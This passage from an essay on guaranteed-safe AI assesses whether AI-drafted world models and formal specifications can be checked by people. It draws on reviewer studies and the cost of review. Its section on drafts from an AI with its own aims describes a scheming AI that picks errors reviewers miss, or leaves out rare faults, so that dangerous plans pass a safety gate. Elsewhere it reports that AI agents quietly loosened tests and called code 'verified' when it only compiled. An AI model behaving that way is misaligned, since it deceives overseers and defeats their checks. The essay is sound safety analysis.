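where *next* runs the detailed simulation for an hour. Anything that is impossible in the simple model is then impossible in the detailed one. If the detailed battery never loses more than 1/60 of a unit in a minute, a simple model that allows a loss of one unit an hour covers it, apart from a small correction for rounding. In both models, a battery with ten units lasts about ten hours at the very least.

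The proof for seL4 connected its C code to a short specification in this way. AI provers have since made such proofs much easier to produce, so this is where they could help world models most. People could read the simple model while a machine proves that it covers thousands of lines of simulation. They could also add margins to the simple model without worrying about its accuracy. In the glue example, a robot could treat a joint as loose until a full minute has passed, which is correct for any glue that cures within a minute.

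But the chain of proofs stops at the most detailed model. Finding out whether a real battery ever loses more than 1/60 of a unit in a minute takes measurement and people who understand batteries. If the AI's simulation leaves out a fault that drains the battery in seconds, the simple model will too, unless somebody, by luck or foresight, makes its margins wide enough to include the fault.

### Does the model have to be as clever as the AI?

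In the argument about bridges and software described near the start, Greenblatt was the sceptic and Skalse the defender. Greenblatt thought that building a readable world model that could predict the world about as well as the AI was very likely unworkable, even with vast amounts of AI labour. Skalse replied that the model need only predict the variables in the specification. Greenblatt was not persuaded. He compared this to asking a text predictor to handle only scientific papers in lower case, which he thought would be just as hard as predicting text in general. His test case was code with an unknown flaw, which even a cautious model would have to tell apart from safe code to avoid blocking every program.

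Suppose an AI writes a program that may contain a buffer overflow, a mistake that lets an attacker write to memory the program should not touch. A gate could try to predict whether the program has one, but it might then need to be as good at finding flaws as the AI is at hiding them. The gate could instead require the AI to prove that no input causes an overflow. Finding that proof may be very hard, but the AI has to do it. The gate needs only a model of the processor, a definition of an overflow and a proof checker, because code with an overflow has no valid proof.

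In October 2026, Claude's proofs for 123 open-source libraries showed that this can work on ordinary code, and the work exposed overflows that years of random testing had missed. The checker was far less capable than the AI, but it didn't have to block every program. If 990 of 1,000 programs are safe and the AI can prove 800 of them, a gate that releases only proven programs will release those 800 and refuse the other 200, including all ten with flaws. A gate that instead predicted flaws, catching nine of the ten flawed programs and never refusing safe code, would release 991 programs, one of them flawed. As AI gets better at writing proofs, the first gate should refuse fewer safe programs.

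So Skalse was right about this kind of flaw, though Greenblatt's argument still applies to others. Suppose a program resets a password by sending a link to whatever address the request contains. It never crashes, so a proof about memory succeeds, but anyone can take over any account. To prevent this, somebody has to think of the rule that links go only to the registered address. A gate like this can catch new instances of a known kind of flaw, but it will miss a kind that nobody has specified or that depends on hardware behaviour outside the model.

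Later in the exchange, Greenblatt agreed that people can make AI safer through specific checks on its outputs, such as requiring it to prove things about its code. He asked whether a purpose-built world model would allow any checks that existing tools could not. Skalse suggested a model of the human body detailed enough to prove whether a chemical is harmful to swallow. He said this could make a drug-designing AI safer even if the AI knew many things the model left out. He thought useful models would cover narrow subjects in depth.

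Drug safety is a much harder test than buffer overflows. Processor makers publish the rules their chips are supposed to follow, so an AI can turn them into a model and people can compare it with real chips. Nobody has a list of all the ways a molecule can hurt a person. If the model leaves one out, a harmful drug can pass with a valid proof, and an AI that searches widely for effective drugs may well find such a drug. The model could instead treat every effect that biologists don't understand as harmful. That would be sound, but it would rule out nearly every new drug. To do better, the model would have to predict toxicity about as well as the AI does, as Greenblatt said.

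## Can people check what the AI has drafted, and will the help come in time?

Even if an AI drafts a good world model and specification, somebody has to check that they are good. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) describes a workflow in which AI agents write the code, the specification, the proof and the tests, and calls reviewing the formal statements "the one duty that remains human". The few experiments on how well people do this are not encouraging.

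### How well people read formal statements

Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, asked 62 adults to check specifications for robots playing capture the flag on a small grid. The specifications had 17 to 49 symbols each and were written in signal temporal logic, a notation for stating what must happen and when. Participants had to decide whether every plan that met a specification would win the game for the blue team, some would lose, or no plan could meet it. They were right 45 per cent of the time on average. Half of the specifications were valid, so someone who approved all of them without reading would have scored about 50 per cent.

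When a specification allowed the blue team to lose, participants were wrong more often than right. Such a specification might require blue to reach the flag within 20 steps and never touch a red player, but omit that blue must carry the flag home to win. Each stated requirement is correct, so the reader has to notice that one is missing, as reviewers of safety specifications often must.

Participants who knew formal methods scored somewhat higher, but they tended to be overconfident. People were almost equally confident whether their answers were right or wrong. Rewriting the formulas in English or drawing them as decision trees made no detectable difference.

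Only 13 of the 62 participants were familiar with formal methods, so the experiment provides little evidence about specialists. Siu and colleagues also found 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that claimed people could interpret specifications of this kind, and none had tested the claim on anyone other than its authors.

People with training also make mistakes. *Little Tricky Logic* (2022) examines misconceptions about a related logic, and points out that a verification tool checks whatever property its user wrote, even if the user meant something else. Siu and colleagues describe studies in which students and researchers often made mistakes when translating English into formulas but did well at translating formulas into English. This is encouraging for a scheme in which AI writes the formulas and people read them, but a reviewer also has to work out what a formula permits, which is harder than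 translating it.

Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence about specialists in *AuXSpec*. They had AI systems write Lean specifications and programs for about 3,000 programming problems. One of the researchers, who had experience with Lean, then checked 300 of the results against the original problems without AI help. Automated tests and AI judges had already accepted all 300. The reviewer found errors in 21, and a later attempt to prove a program correct revealed one more.

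Nine of the faulty specifications had already passed a proof meant to check them. Each specification had two versions, one easy to read and one that a computer could run on test cases, and the researchers had proved that the two agreed. In these nine, both versions contained the same misunderstanding of the problem, so the proof succeeded.

The attempts to prove agreement exposed five faulty specifications, and the reviewer caught three of them. One that the reviewer missed appeared to mean that, for every position in a list, A holds exactly when B does. Lean grouped the symbols differently, so the formula required B to hold exactly when the statement "if the position is in the list, then A holds" was true. Past the end of the list, that statement is automatically true, so B had to hold there too, and no output could satisfy the formula.

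Five cases are too few to give a precise rate, but a specialist who catches about 60 per cent of the errors can't certify a safety specification on their own. The reviewer also found errors at least as often in easy problems as in hard ones, so the simple parts need careful checking too.

In a second review, two people examined 100 specifications written by models that Wang and colleagues had trained. All 100 had passed the automatic checks, but the reviewers found errors in ten. Each of the ten left out a limit on the inputs, such as a guarantee that the answer fits in 32 bits.

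Asking readers for their opinion reveals much less. In *SpecSyn* (2026), 17 graduate students trained in a specification language rated AI-written specifications about as highly as the reference ones. The AI's specifications may have been as good, but the ratings don't establish that, since Siu's participants approved many faulty specifications.

### How long the reading takes

A world model and specification for a real system would probably run to thousands or tens of thousands of lines. The abstract specification of seL4 has 4,900 lines. The definitions behind the main xv6 theorem, together with the processor model, come to 25,839 lines. Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit on its own, which Ammann's 2026 thesis for ARIA gives as an example of what agents can now write.

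Adults read ordinary English at about 240 words a minute. At that speed, a person would read 1,440 lines of formal text an hour if each line had ten words and symbols. But a common guideline for inspecting software is at most 200 lines an hour, because reviewers who go faster miss more mistakes. Formal models may need an even slower pace.

| Text to review | Lines | Hours at reading speed | Hours at 200 lines an hour |
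|---|---|---|---|
| Specification the size of seL4's | 4,900 | 3 | 25 |
| Model the size of the toolkit | 16,000 | 11 | 80 |
| Definitions and processor model for xv6 | 25,839 | 18 | 129 |

Eighty hours is two working weeks, or four if the reviewer can concentrate for only four hours a day. People would have needed an estimated 2 to 17 weeks to write the toolkit by hand. Reviewing a draft of that size could therefore take as long as writing it, by the lowest estimate, or about an eighth as long, by the highest.

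One careful reading isn't enough. If the 16,000 lines contain 50 mistakes and each reviewer independently catches 60 per cent of them, one reviewer leaves 20 mistakes on average, two leave 8, three leave about 3, and five leave about 0.5. Five reviewers would spend 400 hours in total, far less than the 11 person-years that went into proving seL4 correct.

The weakest part of this estimate is its assumption that reviewers catch mistakes independently. Wang and colleagues gave their two reviewers 20 specifications in common, and both found the same two errors and no others. Those may have been the only errors. But if reviewers tend to miss the same mistakes, the fifth reviewer adds very little, and the number of mistakes left stays close to 20.

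Reviewing a single model that changes slowly is therefore manageable, but keeping up with models written at the speed of AI is harder. If agents wrote models as fast as they wrote the xv6 proof, one day's output would take 60 hours to review, or a day's work for 15 people reading four hours each. Sutton described this limit in 2001, when he wrote that a body of knowledge that people have to check can't grow beyond what they can check.

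### Showing people a case

Concrete examples seem to help reviewers more than a clearer layout does. English text and decision trees made no detectable difference to Siu's participants. Developers in the TiCoder study, however, judged code correctly about twice as often when they answered the software's questions about particular inputs and outputs. A reviewer who would overlook a missing rule about carrying the flag home would probably object at once to a plan in which the blue team takes the flag and stays put.

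*Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) describes AI agents that built verified programs for checking the answers of automatic solvers. Independent reviewers, who had to back up their objections with counterexamples, found specification defects that the agents' own tests had missed. Some came from the published standards the agents were following.

Software can also direct reviewers to the parts that most need attention. *Bridging Natural Language and Interactive What-If Interfaces via LLM-Generated Declarative Specifications* (2026) concludes that language models work as screeners that flag most faulty specifications, but are not reliable enough to make the final decision. Suppose a model has 1,000 clauses, 20 of them faulty, and the screener flags 150, including 18 of the faulty ones. Reviewers can spend most of their time on those 150 clauses, but if they skip the rest, they will miss two faults.

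The order of work matters too, because people readily approve what is put in front of them. The audit procedure in *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (2026) starts with the claim in the author's own words, including its assumptions and conclusion, and compares the AI's formal version with it. Similarly, *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* argues that a specification is a requirement only if it is written before the code, because one written afterwards just describes what the code does.

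Some checks take only minutes. In a passage that theHigherGeometer (2026) quoted on Mastodon, Xena points out that in about 38 of the 290 OpenAI manuscripts with Lean code, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, which had been open since 1960, but the headline theorem in its Lean code is a corollary. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, but anyone who heard only that the paper had a machine-checked proof would probably have assumed that the proof covered the conjecture.

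### What the kernel protects

The trusted kernel protects proofs of any length from a careless or hostile AI. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, presents a 43.1-million-line proof of one of the largest theorems in mathematics, written with help from AI agents. At 200 lines an hour, one person would need about 120 working years to read it.

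Readers need to check only the statement and the definitions behind it, not the proof. Lean also has several independent kernels, as de Moura notes, which helps guard against a bug in any one of them.

The other artifacts have no such protection:

| Artifact | Does the kernel protect it? | What else can expose a bad draft |
|---|---|---|
| Proof | Yes | A second kernel |
| Specification | No | Test cases, reviewers, a rival draft |
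| World model | No | Measurements, reviewers, a rival draft |
| Software that reads the files and reports the verdict | No | A second version, or a proof of its own |

The last row is easy to overlook. In *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, no human read the parsers, the programs that turn text files into formulas. A review found that a spurious proof could be accepted because two trusted components parsed the same text differently. The kernel had checked the steps of that proof correctly, but they proved a different formula from the intended one.

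### Drafts from an AI with aims of its own

Most bad drafts can be explained without assuming that the AI intended harm. *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* lists changes that AI systems typically make without mentioning them. The systems replace a statement with an easier one, add assumptions, repair an author's faulty argument, loosen a test, or report that something is "verified" when the code only compiled. The xv6 and CompCert agents did some of these things while trying to finish their work.

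An AI's unintentional mistakes are unlikely to depend on where reviewers look, so reviewers who usually catch 60 per cent of mistakes should catch about 60 per cent of these. But a scheming AI, one that hides its own aims while appearing to cooperate, could choose its errors. If it can predict which kinds of error reviewers overlook, nearly all its deliberate errors will be of those kinds, and reviewers will catch far fewer than 60 per cent of them.

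Such an AI would do best to leave things out of its draft, because reviewers would have no false statement to notice. On the island, for example, it could leave out the rare fault that drains the battery in seconds. If the same AI later proposed plans for the grid, it would know which dangerous plans would pass the gate. Engineers can reduce this danger by having one system draft the model and a different one propose the plans, though two systems from the same company may have the same aims.

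Ammann accepts part of this objection when she writes that how much AI can help "still depends on how aligned and reliable these systems are". This concession is significant because guaranteed-safe AI was attractive partly as a way to use a powerful AI without trusting it. It doesn't affect proofs, but it means that a dishonest AI can safely contribute to world models and specifications only as much as people can check.

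### Rival drafts

One way to check an AI-drafted model is to have different AI systems draft it separately and ask engineers to judge the cases where the drafts disagree. Engineers might check specifications the same way.

Suppose two AI systems each have a 10 per cent chance of leaving a certain rare fault out of their drafts. If their omissions are independent, both will leave it out 1 per cent of the time. But if half of each system's omissions happen because the fault appears in none of the text that either system trained on, both will leave it out at least 5 per cent of the time, and more drafts can't bring the figure below that.

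The nine faulty specifications that came with a proof of agreement are an extreme example, because the software had derived the second version of each from the first and so copied the mistake. Rival drafts are most useful when they rely on different sources. One AI might work from the equipment manuals, for example, and another from interviews with the people who repair the equipment.

AI systems can also review each other. *SWE-Proof* (2026) describes agents that fix real software problems and prove their fixes correct. It assigns the review to separate agents, on the grounds that an agent is a poor judge of whether its own specification is faithful. In about 3,000 audits for weakness, the reviewers found two specifications that a wrong program could satisfy. In about 3,000 more, they found no specification that conflicted with the original request.

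These figures could mean that the specifications were very good or that the reviewers weren't very thorough. *SWE-Proof* calibrates its reviewers on specifications produced in a different way, so some doubt remains. Planting a few known errors among the real specifications would help settle this, and engineers could measure human reviewers the same way.

### Narrower assistants

The modelling assistants Ammann proposes in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* would be narrow AI systems trained to be very good at the modelling language. A system with few other abilities can still be wrong, but it is much less likely to carry out a long deception.

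ARIA has since moved away from this idea, and its teams now use general models. These probably draft better than anything ARIA could have trained, but their motives are also the ones people have most reason to worry about.

Wang and colleagues' results suggest that narrow assistants remain practical. They trained an open model with 27 billion parameters, small by current standards, to write specifications, rewarding it when test cases gave the right results. Before training, it produced an acceptable specification within four attempts for 14 per cent of the 300 test problems. After training, it did so for 84 per cent, or 253 problems. The best general models in the comparison, Kimi-K3 and Claude Opus 5, did so for 251 and 244.

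The trained model's lead is too small to matter, and the comparison did not include newer general models. But it shows that a small model whose weights anyone can inspect can match much larger ones at specifying short programming problems. Specifying a power grid takes a great deal of other knowledge, though, and a narrow assistant would become less narrow if it were given that knowledge.

### Dickson's argument about timing

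Andrew Dickson's fourth objection to formal verification for AI safety is that AI's help will come too late. He agreed in 2024 that AI would improve theorem proving, but argued that the greatest difficulties come earlier, in modelling the world, specifying safety and measuring starting conditions. He took artificial general intelligence (AGI) to mean a computer version of a human expert. Human experts have spent something like millions of hours on physics, biological modelling and brain scanning without getting close to the models a safety proof would need. He doubted that even several orders of magnitude more experts would be enough. He expected major help only from superintelligence, if at all, and by then the dangers would already have arrived.

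Dickson quoted Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro as acknowledging the problem, but their worry in *Provably safe systems* (2023) was narrower. They wanted to replace neural networks with ordinary code that people could verify, and one way was to have an AI express its own knowledge as code. Humans can do this to some extent, as when a scientist writes down how objects fall. Tegmark and Omohundro feared that an AI might need at least human-level general intelligence to convert all of its knowledge, by which point, according to some researchers, it would "already be too late". Dickson's quotation replaced "this" with "[formal modeling]", which made the worry sound as if it covered models of the world in general.

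They also suggested getting round the problem by having a second AI, with full access to the first one's network, extract the knowledge, so the first AI would not have to explain itself. They intended humans to write the specifications, with AI helping to make sure that nothing important was missing.

Ammann replied to Dickson that modelling assistants would resemble the programming assistants people already used, and pointed to WorldCoder as an early example. She also thought the necessary abilities were arriving through steady improvement in mathematics and coding, and that they did not imply a sudden leap to superintelligence.

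### What has happened since 2024

AI has improved at proving theorems faster than either side's argument required. Omohundro told Dickson in 2024 that several experts expected AI to reach the level of a human PhD at theorem proving by 2026. Xena's *FLT* (2026) reports that in September 2026 an internal Anthropic model produced a complete Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the last item on a 20-year-old list of 100 challenges. The blog's author had been working on his own version.

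Dickson was too pessimistic about the kind of AI that modelling would require. Claude Opus 5 writes explicit models of glue and wind for a robot, and several systems write correct specifications for most short programs. These systems are not superintelligent, since they still fall short of experts at some tasks, such as choosing the abstractions for a large proof. Ammann was right that useful drafting would arrive before superintelligence.

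But Dickson's examples were viruses, human bodies and misinformation, and AI-written models have not come close to supporting guarantees about any of these. His argument is also stronger for some parts of the work than others. A million copies of an expert-level AI, running around the clock, would work nearly 9 billion hours a year, compared with the millions he credited to people. That much extra labour ought to help a lot with writing models, searching the literature and looking for errors. It would help much less with measurement, because adding experts doesn't make brain scanners run or laboratory cultures grow any faster.

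Whether the help is too late depends on which danger it has to come before. Ammann has in mind a range of AI abilities that starts where AI can greatly increase the harm a malicious person could do, and ends where it could discover new physical principles by reasoning alone. She does not claim that her approach would contain a system at the upper end.

In software, AI became able to help and to do harm at the same time, because the models that find security holes can also prove that there are none. In biology, AI could easily become able to help an attacker before it can help write a sound world model, perhaps years before. Someone who wants to cause an epidemic needs only one virus that works, whereas the world model has to recognise every virus that would.

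Time pressure also makes careful review less likely. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) say they are "deeply concerned" by calls to formalize everything as quickly as possible, and that doing it badly would probably cause lasting damage. A delay of a few weeks does little harm in mathematics, but a government that received a promising model of a new virus during an outbreak would find it much harder to wait a month while people read it.
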